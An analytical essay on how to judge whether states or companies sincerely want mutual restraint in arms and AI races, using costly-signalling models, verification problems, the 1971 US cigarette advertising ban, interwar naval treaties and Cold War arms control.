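Suppose an analyst gives an actor a 50 per cent chance of being sincere. The analyst expects 95 per cent of sincere actors and 80 per cent of insincere ones to say publicly that they want joint restraint. With 100 actors of each kind, 175 would say it, of whom 95, or 54 per cent, would be sincere. Now suppose that 40 per cent of sincere actors and 5 per cent of insincere ones would make a real sacrifice, such as shelving a weapon that was ready to deploy. Of the 45 actors that would do so, 40, or 89 per cent, would be sincere.

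| What the actor does | Sincere actors | Insincere actors | Chance that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it wants joint restraint | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Does not say so | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Makes the sacrifice | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Does not make it | 60% | 95% | 39% |

These percentages are invented, but the pattern is general. The sacrifice is strong evidence of sincerity because few insincere actors would make it. Its absence is only weak evidence of insincerity, since most sincere actors wouldn't make it either and may be too afraid of restraining alone. The reverse holds for statements, where saying the expected thing is very weak evidence but refusing to say it is probably informative.

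The starting estimate matters too. If the analyst had begun at 10 per cent, the same sacrifice would have raised the estimate only to 47 per cent. Repeating a speech usually adds little evidence, because an insincere actor with a reason to give it once usually has the same reason to give it again. An analyst who mistakenly treated ten speeches as independent evidence would go from 50 to 85 per cent.

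### Four ways to pay for credibility

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make their words more believable. They can sink costs by paying at once for something like mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands, usually with a public commitment that exposes them to audience costs if they don't follow through. In his model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. He found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes bluff.

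In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more mechanisms by asking when the actor incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the actor does later. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies all four to artificial intelligence.

| Signal | When the actor pays | Example in AI |
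|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in facilities for testing AI systems |
| Tied hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can offset the cost by how it acts later | Investment in AI models that are easier to interpret |

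In December 2017 Quek tested how people respond to these signals. He told 1,707 American adults that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and varied what the threat cost the country making it. They rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. A high sunk cost raised the average rating from 3.42 to 4.27, and tied hands raised it from 4.45 to 4.91. Instalment costs had no clear effect compared with a costless threat. A low cost was no more convincing than no cost, unless the country could recover it by carrying out the threat, in which case the rating rose from 3.11 to 4.04. People may judge promises of restraint differently from threats. The ratings also measure only what observers find convincing, and an insincere actor can learn that too.

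Sunk costs seem to be weaker evidence of restraint than of resolve. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state approaching such a lead would gain even more than a restrained one from being left alone, so it would willingly incur the same sunk cost and break its promise later. Tied hands may also fail as a signal, since voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising, such as assets that the country places in escrow and forfeits if it breaks its promise, though the sums might have to be enormous. They also note that intentions can change when new leaders take over or power corrupts the current ones. Even a convincing signal is therefore evidence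 about the people now in charge, and an analyst should trust it less as time passes.

### How large a concession should be

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) concludes that trustworthy actors can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He discusses Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West in this light. To build trust, a concession has to be large enough that an exploitative actor would not copy it, yet small enough that a trustworthy but fearful actor will make it.

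*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out his model with simple numbers. Trustworthy actors have the Stag Hunt ranking, with R at 2 and T at 1, while exploitative actors have the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking, with T at 2 and R at 1. For both, P is 0 and S is −1. Two actors, each unsure which kind the other is, choose at the same time whether to restrain or compete. They see the result and choose again. The stakes in the first round are α times those in the second.

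Suppose that only trustworthy actors show restraint in the first round, and that they do so again in the second only if the other side did too. An exploitative actor that copies them in the first round gives up α, whatever its rival does. If the rival is trustworthy, the exploitative actor can then exploit it in the second round for a gain of 2. If the rival is trustworthy with probability t, copying is worthwhile only if α is below 2t.

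Compared with competing, a trustworthy actor that restrains itself in the first round gains α + 2 if its rival is trustworthy and loses α if it is not. It therefore restrains itself if t(α + 2) is greater than (1 − t)α. The concession works if α is between two thirds and 2 when t is one third, or between 0.2 and 0.25 when t is one tenth. A workable range exists however deep the distrust, as Kydd argued, but it becomes very narrow, and real rivals have to find it without knowing t or each other's payoffs.

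Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all students at Purdue University, who played for money. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the first-round concessions when α was 0.2, but nearly 85 per cent when α was 2, so larger concessions were better evidence of trustworthiness. However, trustworthy players competed 43 per cent of the time in situations where they should have made the concession. Even with high trust and the most favourable stakes, two trustworthy players both showed restraint in the second round only 54 per cent of the time. If government leaders are anything like these students, failing to make a concession is weak evidence of bad intentions.

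However, the concession in this model shows which players would keep to a truce without enforcement, which is slightly different from showing which are sincere. Both kinds of player prefer joint restraint to joint competition, so even an exploitative one may sincerely want a treaty with penalties.

Subtracting 2 from each of the earlier Deadlock payoffs puts them on this scale, with T at 0.5, R at −0.5, P at 0 and S at −1. A Deadlock actor also gives up α by restraining in the first round, but it gains only 0.5 by exploiting a trustworthy rival in the second, because it cares less about what its rival does. It would copy the concession only if α were below 0.5t, or one sixth when t is one third. A concession of half the later stakes would therefore be too large for this Deadlock actor to copy, though an exploitative actor might still make it. So a modest sacrifice can be good evidence that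 an actor wants joint restraint but a poor reason to trust it without enforcement. This depends on the payoffs, since a Deadlock actor with more to gain from competing alone would copy larger concessions.

### Reading a conditional pledge

A promise to hold back if a rival does too is hard to weigh because the actor may never have to act on it. Two rivals can both make this promise and go on racing without breaking it, because neither has to hold back while the other competes. Their continued competition therefore doesn't show that either was lying. Naming a date for both sides to stop would remove the excuse that the other side is still competing.

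The first thing to check in a conditional promise is its trigger. "If others slow down" could refer to an announcement, a measured fall in spending or a shutdown confirmed by inspectors, and "others" could mean one rival or all of them. The actor can more easily deny that the condition has been met if the trigger is vague, or if the actor is the only judge of whether the rival has done enough. Refusing one particular inspector shows little, because the actor may have good reason to think that inspector biased, but refusing every outside judge more strongly suggests that the actor wants a way out.

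The penalty for breach affects both whether an actor keeps a pledge and whether it signs one it intends to break. With the original Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, an actor whose rival has stopped gains 1 by breaking its pledge, so it keeps the pledge only if the penalty exceeds 1. With the original Deadlock payoffs of 2.5, 1.5, 2 and 1, an actor might sign so that its rival stops, and then compete. It would get 2.5 minus the penalty, which exceeds the 2 from joint competition only if the penalty is below 0.5. A penalty of 0.7 would therefore keep the Deadlock actor from signing, but it would not make the Prisoner's Dilemma actor keep its pledge.

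Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between commitment and signalling, which scholars had often confused. The difference matters for pledges because an actor facing a heavy penalty may keep its pledge only to avoid that penalty. Its agreement to the penalty is better evidence of what it wants.

Finally, the analyst should ask whether anyone could ever satisfy the condition. Suppose a pledge earns an actor 0.05 in goodwill, and the penalty for breaking it is ruinous. The Deadlock actor loses 0.5 if the condition is met, because it then has to accept joint restraint, but it will still sign if it thinks the chance of that is below one in ten. A company that promises to stop once every competitor in the world has verifiably stopped may also be signing because it thinks the condition is unlikely to be met.

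But a sincere actor that is terrified of restraining alone might set the same condition. What it does next can help tell the two apart. A sincere actor benefits if the condition becomes achievable, so it has a reason to pay for better verification, open its own sites to inspectors, or say what weaker assurance it would accept. An insincere actor has a reason to add a new condition whenever the old one is close to being met.

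### Other reasons for holding back

An actor may make a real sacrifice for reasons unrelated to joint restraint. In the worked example, only 5 per cent of insincere actors made the sacrifice. If other motives led 20 per cent of them to make it, the sacrifice would raise the estimate to 67 per cent instead of 89. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends considering how easily an actor could fake a signal and how the signal's meaning changes with context and as perverse incentives develop. If a gesture wins praise, for example, insincere actors will start to copy it.

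An actor that is ahead may want everyone to stop because a freeze would preserve its lead. This preference may be sincere even if it is selfish, but it may vanish once the actor falls behind. The analyst can check whether the actor also called for restraint when it was behind, and whether it would accept terms that let rivals catch up before everyone stops. A leader's own pause is also weaker evidence that it wants restraint if its lead is so large that pausing puts little of it at risk.

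If the motive is publicity, the restraint should be greatest where people can see it. A company might publicize a launch delay while continuing to develop the product at full speed. Its spending, hiring, use of computing power, and behavior after the press loses interest are better guides than the announcement. It also helps to know whether the company had already decided to cancel a project before presenting the cancellation as a sacrifice.

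A delay caused by a technical fault can also look like restraint. A company that postpones a product because it doesn't work, or because releasing it would be dangerous or bring lawsuits, might have done so whatever its rivals did. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its advanced cybersecurity capabilities. Such a decision may concern one model more than the race. Engineering records from before the delay can show whether there was a fault, and the date work resumed is also evidence. If the company returns to full speed as soon as engineers fix the problem, while its rivals are still competing, the delay was probably about the product. If it keeps holding back after the repair and offers to continue for as long as its rivals do the same, the fault no longer explains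 its conduct.

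## Reading behaviour towards rules and their enforcement

An actor that pledges restraint can decide later whether to keep the pledge. A rule that binds every competitor removes that freedom. An actor that supports or opposes such a rule is also taking a position on what everyone will do, whereas in a race it chooses only its own conduct. If all the competitors would obey, the actor gets R (joint restraint) with the rule and P (joint competition) without it. Ordinary competition never presents a choice between R and P, so a vote or a lobbying campaign can be better evidence of what an actor wants than years of competitive conduct.

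Rules bring more than restraint, however. Let c be what a rule costs the actor in inspections, paperwork and lost flexibility, and let b be any other benefit it brings, such as keeping new competitors out. An actor that expects everyone to obey supports the rule if

R + b − c > P.

Support therefore shows only that R − P is greater than c − b. In the earlier examples, R − P was 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and −0.5 in Deadlock. So the Deadlock actor will support a rule whose side benefits exceed its costs by more than 0.5, and the Prisoner's Dilemma actor will oppose one whose costs exceed its side benefits by more than 1. An analyst has to estimate b and c before inferring an actor's preference from its position on a rule.

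### The ban on cigarette commercials

The American ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, in force from January 1971, is a good test because the companies had offered to withdraw their broadcast advertisements. Doron's *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (1979) explains that six firms controlled over 99 per cent of the market and made about one and a half cents on a packet, which left little room to compete on price. They competed through advertising instead, mostly to win smokers from one another. Tobacco executives said the same, though they had an obvious reason to deny recruiting new smokers. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* supports them, finding that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after 1971 but did stimulate competition before the ban.

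From 1968, the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to air both sides of a controversy, gave the cigarette companies another reason to want their own commercials off the air. Stations had to carry one anti-smoking message for every four cigarette commercials, according to *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*. Doron values this free airtime at about $50 million a year.

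Judge Skelly Wright dissented when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971). He wrote that no cigarette company could stop advertising for fear of losing ground to the others, yet their commercials prompted anti-smoking messages that drove customers away. An example with invented figures shows why they kept advertising. Suppose one of six equal firms spends a dollar on commercials, which win it $1.10 of profit from its rivals. The anti-smoking messages that follow cost the industry 30 cents, of which this firm bears 5. The firm gains 5 cents, while the industry loses $1.30.

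In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the industry would take its commercials off the air by September 1970 if Congress exempted the agreement from antitrust law. Doron reports that the industry rejected the broadcasters' plan to phase out the commercials over four years. Companies that only wanted to look cooperative would have had little reason to turn down the slower exit. Congress passed a ban instead of granting the exemption.

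Advertising spending fell by $80 million in 1971. Doron says it stayed well below its earlier average for the next five years, but *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, which used company data made public through litigation, found that spending exceeded its pre-ban level within five years. If the later study is right, the companies spent much of the saving competing in newspapers, magazines and other media that the ban still allowed.

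Cigarette sales rose by an average of 2.5 per cent a year in the five years after the ban on cigarette commercials, according to Doron. Wright blamed the ban for an earlier rise, from 528.9 billion cigarettes in 1969 to 536.4 billion in 1970. But he misdated the end of the commercials by a year. They were still on the air in 1970, as were the anti-smoking messages.

The evidence on profits is weaker. In 1968 the stockbrokers Smith, Barney estimated that a ban that year would have raised earnings per share by roughly 25 per cent at R. J. Reynolds and by over 60 per cent at Liggett and Myers and at Lorillard. This forecast helps explain what the companies wanted, whether or not it was accurate. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, examined share returns around the ban and found results that conflict with those of an earlier study.

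### What else the cigarette companies gained

The ban on cigarette commercials had large side benefits for the cigarette companies, so it was not simply a case of Congress solving a Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of the anti-smoking messages left the air along with the commercials. *Advertising bans* (Motta, 2011) cites research by Hamilton which found that those messages had reduced smoking more than the commercials increased it. The ban also made it very hard for a new firm to launch a national brand. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers switched brands less after the ban, which would have made entry harder still.

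The companies also could not count on the market staying as it was. The Federal Trade Commission was preparing to require health warnings in cigarette advertisements, and the Federal Communications Commission was considering its own broadcast ban. The new law delayed the warning requirement and stopped the states from imposing stricter rules on cigarette advertising. The industry was therefore partly choosing which regulation it would get in 1969.

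Motta's model of two firms adds a theoretical reason for caution. In the model, advertising makes similar products seem different, which lets both firms charge more, so a complete ban usually lowers profits. A ban raises profits only if the products would differ a good deal even without advertising and if advertising mostly moves customers between firms. Motta thinks cigarettes are naturally quite similar, since smokers in blind tests can seldom pick out their own brand, and he notes that companies are often the main opponents of advertising bans. Because the American ban left print open, firms could keep building their brands there, so a company could consistently welcome that ban and fight a complete one.

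The companies' offer is still much better evidence of what they wanted than their commercials were. It shows that in 1969 the industry's leaders preferred withdrawing from broadcasting together to competing there while facing anti-smoking messages and the threat of regulation. It does not show that they would have preferred withdrawal in 1967, before the messages began, or that they ever wanted to stop advertising altogether.

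### Why rivals who want a truce may not agree on one

An actor that wants restraint can still oppose a rule, just as one that doesn't want restraint can support it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the inspection needed to verify it, because inspectors who can see that a state isn't building forbidden weapons may also see where it is weak.

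In their model, one state decides in each period whether to arm in secret, and another monitors it. Suppose arming costs the first state 1 and has a one in ten chance of success, and that success would leave it 60 better off than being caught and punished. Ignoring the discounting of later periods, its expected gain from arming is 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5. In return for compliance, the monitoring state offers concessions worth 10, which it withdraws if it detects the attempt or if the attempt succeeds and the new weapons become obvious. If τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded, the first state's expected loss of concessions from arming is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ). It complies only if τ is at least 4/9, or about 44 per cent. If spies and satellites can detect at least that share of attempts, the two states don't need inspectors.

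Otherwise the first state has to admit inspectors, and what they learn may help the monitoring state to attack. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 65 to the monitoring state, and attacking would be worth 60 without inspections. Inspections that raise the value of attacking to 63 are safe, but if they raise it to 70, the monitoring state does better to break the agreement. If every inspection regime that reaches 44 per cent reveals this much, no agreement is possible, although both states would gain from one that each could trust the other to keep. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that similar results hold when both sides can arm.

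Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that limits on land and air forces would have required. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down, and ministers worried that France would then stop believing Britain's guarantee to defend it against Germany. An observer could have mistaken this attempt to hide weakness for a plan to arm.

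American officials made this kind of mistake over Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security. That office was also responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to want access. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so Iraq also had a security reason to obstruct them. Senior American officials concluded from the obstruction that Iraq had weapons to hide. Iraq did plan to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, but the obstruction was poor evidence of what it had at the time.

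Negotiators can also redesign inspections, which allows a better test. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspecting missile facilities at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections on their own soil either. In the second round, negotiators devised narrower inspections, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987. The Soviet leadership had changed by then, so the new inspections may not fully explain the agreement, but Coe and Vaynman report that disputes over verification delayed the treaty after the two sides had settled the limits.

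The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) takes a much less charitable view of failed agreements, denying that states with hostile designs are willing to limit the weapons they consider critical to their goals. Coe and Vaynman's model cannot refute this, because it assumes that arming wastes resources that the two sides could otherwise share. The model shows that states that want an agreement can fail to reach one, but not that any particular state wants one. Their historical evidence counts more strongly against the Institute's view, because it includes rivals who limited the weapons that were easy to monitor and kept building the others. General hostility alone would not produce that pattern, though the rivals may also have valued some limits more than others.

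### Limits on battleships

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy capped the size, guns and total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers, then the most powerful weapons at sea. The treaty provided no inspectors. These ships took years to build, usually in the open, and the Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Spies could miss small breaches of the tonnage limits, but the powers thought these hardly mattered. Nobody outside the treaty could punish a violator, so the deterrent to cheating was the prospect that rivals would notice in time and build ships of their own.

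The Washington treaty and its successor, the London Naval Treaty of 1930, suppressed competition in large warships until the mid-1930s. This is good evidence that their members preferred joint restraint in capital ships to a race, at least on the terms they had negotiated, but not that they wanted to stop arming. The Washington treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and the navies soon began competing in cruisers instead. There were no limits on aircraft or land forces.

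The move to cruisers does not show that the powers had only pretended to want restraint, because building cruisers while rivals build them leaves R − P for cruisers unknown, as in any other race. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan extended the limits to cruisers, which is better evidence that they preferred restraint there too. Partial rules will often shift competition to what they don't cover, and an analyst should look at whether the actor then tries to close the gap or keep it open.

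### When enforcement starts or ends

Changes in enforcement can help distinguish the three games if the analyst considers penalties and monitoring separately. The table assumes that the rule covers everyone, has no side benefits and imposes little burden.

| Game | When somebody proposes the rule | If penalties end but rivals can still see one another | If monitoring ends too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Supports it, though assurance might be enough | Keeps restraining while it trusts its rivals to do so | Keeps restraining only if it has other grounds for trust |
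| Prisoner's Dilemma | Supports it if it expects rivals to obey | Competes, unless it fears that rivals will respond in kind | Competes |
| Deadlock | Opposes it | Competes | Competes |

A Deadlock actor will also try to evade a rule it failed to stop, but evasion alone doesn't identify it. With the payoffs used earlier, a Deadlock actor and a Prisoner's Dilemma actor each gain 1 by breaking the rule while the rival obeys. If inspectors catch a violator with probability d and fine it F, both actors obey when dF is above 1 and cheat when it is below 1. With a fine of 3, for example, both obey if the detection rate is one half and cheat if it is one fifth.

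The Prisoner's Dilemma actor and the Deadlock actor disagree about the inspectors. Suppose a government abolishes the inspectorate and everyone starts to compete. Restoring it would raise the Prisoner's Dilemma actor's payoff from 2 to 3 and lower the Deadlock actor's from 2 to 1.5. The first would vote to bring back the inspectors, even though it had been glad to escape them, and the second would vote against. An analyst should therefore look for actors that break a rule but lobby for its enforcement against everyone, themselves included. They are behaving as people in a Prisoner's Dilemma would, though they may look like hypocrites.

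The order in which actors return to competing is also evidence of what they want. An actor that resumes competing while it expects all the others to keep restraining themselves cannot be in a Stag Hunt. Those that follow may be in any of the three games. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, so the battleships Britain and the United States built later are weak evidence of whether they had wanted the limits to last. Even the first actor to leave may have changed its mind since it joined. Coe and Vaynman attribute the end of the naval treaties to political changes in Japan and Germany.

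A similar comparison is possible just before a rule takes effect. The cigarette companies were still running commercials in 1970, after offering to withdraw them. This was consistent with their offer, because each company's rivals were also free to advertise. A company that kept advertising after all the others had stopped early would have shown that it was not in a Stag Hunt, though it could still have sincerely supported the ban.

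It can be difficult to date the end of enforcement. The National Institute for Public Policy complains that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, enforcement ends when violators stop expecting a response, which may be years before a treaty expires. An analyst who used the treaty's expiry date would wrongly record violations from those years as conduct under enforcement.

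A Stag Hunt is not the only possible explanation for restraint that outlasts a rule. Hockey players may have kept their helmets on out of habit when the league made them optional. A navy cannot start building a battleship the week after a treaty lapses if its shipyards have closed and its designers have left. The analyst has to wait at least as long as the rivals would need to start competing again, and check whether any of them are preparing to.

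### Rules that attract the wrong supporters

Some rules benefit the actors who are already ahead. John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that governments have usually pursued several at once. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. In the formula above, an advantage over outsiders is part of b. We can find out how much that advantage matters to an actor by watching how it responds when somebody proposes to remove it. A company that supports licensing for its industry, but turns against it once an amendment makes licences easy for newcomers to get, probably cared more about keeping newcomers out than about restraint. The same test applies to AI companies that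 lobby for regulation.

How to interpret a vote on a rule depends on whom the rule binds. If it binds the actor's rival but not the actor, the choice is between T and P, and everyone in the three games prefers T. If it binds the actor but not its main rival, the choice is between S and P, and everyone prefers P. Neither vote is evidence about R − P. A government that rejects a treaty because its most dangerous rival has not signed may still sincerely want restraint, and its answer to a version that includes the rival would be far more informative.

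A vote is weak evidence of what someone wants if it could not affect the outcome. A legislator who supports a bill that is certain to fail gets credit for the support without facing the bill's consequences. A company's endorsement is also weak evidence when the rule is already certain to pass, which may partly have been the case for the cigarette companies once two federal agencies were moving against them. So is endorsement of a ban that has no inspectors, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, because a state that intends to cheat can sign it too. Votes in close contests are better evidence, and so is money spent to pass a rule that might otherwise fail.

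## Test case: the Cold War arms races

The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for about four decades, while both governments said they wanted disarmament. Researchers questioned politicians about the race while it was happening, and historians have since read some of each side's secret papers. Each side also held back at least once without waiting for the other, which can reveal a preference for joint restraint.

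### Fear and expansion

A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare compares two models of conflict that Jervis set out in 1976. In the spiral model, states that want only security arm out of fear, and each one's weapons frighten the other into buying more. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and treats any concession as a sign of weakness. In both models, a government wrongly expects its policy to make the other side comply. In the first, it threatens a frightened state, which arms further. In the second, it conciliates an aggressor, which demands more. The policy that works in one model is likely to make things worse in the other.

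A spiral can occur even when everyone reasons well. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) finds a rational basis for it in the security dilemma, in which a state cannot easily make itself safer without endangering its neighbours. But bad reasoning speeds it up. Suppose an American official thinks the Soviet Union is equally likely to be expansionist or merely afraid, and then learns that it is building more tanks. If he realises that a frightened Soviet Union would build them 95 per cent of the time, and an expansionist one always, his estimate that it is expansionist rises only to 51 per cent. If he instead assumes that Soviet leaders know America is peaceful, he may think a Soviet Union that wanted only security would build them just 20 per cent of the time. His estimate then rises to 83 per cent. A Soviet official can make the same mistake about American bombers.

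Neither model fits neatly into one of the three games. A state that wants only security may still feel safest with more weapons than its rival. It then prefers T (lone competition) to R (joint restraint), as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. An expansionist state also ranks T first, but it may prefer joint restraint to joint competition because it doesn't want to pay for a race it cannot win. Proof that Soviet leaders were aggressive therefore would not show that they were insincere about wanting a treaty.

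Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, concedes that observers can rarely tell from a state's conduct alone whether it is driven by fear or ambition. If they could, he reasons, governments would presumably have recognised when they were in a security dilemma and tried to cope with it. Military writings can also mislead. The political scientists Lebow and Stein complain that Western readers misused Soviet professional discussions of how the army might use force in various contingencies as evidence of an intention to attack.

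### What politicians said they wanted

Researchers had usually modelled the nuclear arms race as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) suggested that it might instead be a "perceptual dilemma", in which the two sides see the payoffs differently and neither sees them correctly. Plous surveyed the United States Senate and a group of stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed both governments' public statements.

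According to Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, each side in a perceptual dilemma most prefers joint arms reductions and least prefers disarming while the other side arms, but believes that the other would most like to arm alone.

| Situation | How each side ranks the outcomes | How each side thinks its rival ranks them |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T, R, P, S | T, R, P, S |
| Stag Hunt | R, T, P, S | R, T, P, S |
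| Perceptual dilemma | R first, S last | T first |

In a perceptual dilemma, both sides are in something like a Stag Hunt, but neither knows it. A side that believes its rival most wants to arm alone will probably think the chance that the rival will hold back is near zero, well below the one half needed to justify restraint in the earlier Stag Hunt example. So it arms, and the rival, which already suspected it of wanting to arm alone, takes this as proof.

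Believing that a rival ranks T first does not settle whether it prefers joint reductions to a continued race. A senator who thought the Soviet Union was in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and so preferred joint reductions, should have expected it to welcome a treaty with strong enforcement. One who thought it was in Deadlock, and so preferred the race, should have expected it to sign only a treaty it could evade. A survey has to include a question about how the rival ranks these two outcomes to tell the beliefs apart.

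A politician who would love to see his own country armed and its rival disarmed has good reason not to say so on a questionnaire, so a respectable answer, like a public statement, is only weak evidence of what he wants. Senators who want to justify a military budget also have a reason to exaggerate the rival's ambitions.

The Senate was at least a sensible body to ask, because arms treaties needed its approval. The Soviet evidence is weaker, because the stand-ins did not decide Soviet policy and public declarations of a wish for disarmament reveal little when they are so easy to make insincerely.

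For the 1993 paper, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what American and Soviet leaders preferred. These respondents had less reason to flatter either superpower, although neither country was neutral. They were also guessing at other people's preferences. Plous concluded that the perceptual dilemma fitted the arms race better than the Prisoner's Dilemma did. But he wrote that the two sides' preferences had resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma through much of the Cold War, so his conclusion applies to its later years.

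Another Australian survey, which followed up the 1985 paper, found the opposite. Its respondents, drawn from federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, and army and peace groups, more often saw a Prisoner's Dilemma between the superpowers than a perceptual dilemma. Opinions differed between the groups, but respondents often thought both superpowers were aggressive. The two Australian results may differ because the surveys had different respondents or because Soviet policy changed between them. Both surveys record what outsiders believed, which helps explain mistrust but does not show what the Politburo wanted.

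### A simulated arms race

Someone in a perceptual dilemma should respond well to proof that the rival is willing to hold back, while someone who would rather arm alone may take advantage of it. Plous tested this with a computer-simulated arms race in a second paper, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1987). Participants played either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against one of two strategies. Status Quo matched what the participant did, while Disarmament Initiatives cooperated unconditionally at first and then began matching.

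Status Quo kept participants competitive in both games, in their attitudes and emotions as well as their behaviour. Disarmament Initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A rival that only matches a suspicious player's moves gives that player no reason to reconsider, because the player competes and sees only competition in return.

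Initiatives are a manageable risk if lone restraint isn't too dangerous. With the earlier Stag Hunt payoffs (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1), the initiator loses 3 over three rounds of lone restraint, compared with joint competition. Each later round of joint restraint gains it 2, so it recovers the loss in two rounds. If S is −7, it loses 27 and needs 14 rounds to recover. In 1993, Plous advised making the initiatives clear and limited in time, and the time limit at least caps the loss.

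Because Plous designed the games, his experiment could show how people might escape a perceptual dilemma but not whether the superpowers were in one.

### What the archives add

Jervis expects that if both superpowers had wanted only security, their records would show leaders who feared each other, regretted the conflict and avoided settlements mainly for fear of being exploited. American records come closer to this than Soviet ones. He thinks that for most of the Cold War, American officials would gladly have given up the chance of further gains in return for a high degree of security. But they did not believe the Soviet Union would leave things as they were, so they tried to reduce its influence, which had effects that were hard to distinguish from those of expansion.

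Stalin took opportunities to expand in Iran, Turkey and Korea, and held back mainly where he expected a strong Western response. In his letters to Molotov in the autumn of 1945, he treated Britain and the United States as rivals at best and hidden enemies at worst. Jervis cannot imagine any reasonable Western effort that would have persuaded Stalin to do without nuclear weapons. Stalin also needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home, so joint competition gave him something that a truce would have taken away. This makes Deadlock a real possibility.

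His successors were less frightened, but they thought that communism was bound to spread and that they had a duty to help it. In a memorandum the Politburo adopted in January 1967, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko wrote that the United States was trying to stop this and could not possibly succeed. On Jervis's reading, Soviet leaders did not want mutual security if it meant keeping the world as it was.

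That preference, however, concerns who governs which countries, not missiles. Jervis treats the arms competition separately and thinks it may have been a security dilemma from the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union became able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The evidence suggests that from then on, leaders on both sides were driven by fear of falling behind and did not seek superiority to gain political leverage. It also suggests that the details of the nuclear balance did not influence them in crises.

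He makes the argument more strongly for conventional forces in Europe. He sees no reason to believe that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked attack after 1950, yet they kept an army there that was larger than they needed and organised to attack. Western governments had to assume the worst, and the United States built up its nuclear options in response. Few civilian leaders in Moscow knew much about the army's plans, and Brezhnev avoided challenging the generals. An analyst who inferred the Politburo's wishes from the position of its tanks would therefore have been inferring partly what the army wanted.

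A truce may be impossible even when both sides fear inferiority. Jervis points out that if each side feels safe only with the larger army, a shared willingness to give up advantages is illusory. Both would still save money by being equal at a low level of arms instead of a high one, so each prefers mutual restraint (R) to mutual arming (P). But each would rather be ahead than equal, so they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma that goodwill could not solve.

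The answer can also depend on which goal the analyst asks about. When Jervis wrote, scholars had recently argued that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to press the West over Berlin, an offensive aim. But Jervis thinks Khrushchev cared about Berlin because he wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany. The United States could have lived with both aims, and largely accepted them in the 1970s.

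Historians still disagree about what caused the Cold War itself. The orthodox school blames Soviet expansion, while revisionists blame an American drive to open the world to capitalism. Soviet archives cannot refute the revisionist view, because it is about American aims. Jervis thought the Cold War was rooted in a clash of social systems. Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls his astonishment on realising that the scholar best known for the security dilemma did not think it had caused the Cold War. Jervis also warned that even complete records might not show how Moscow would have responded to a more conciliatory West.

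### Gorbachev's cuts

On 7 December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, whatever the West did. He promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them, and to pull out units that specialised in assault river crossings.

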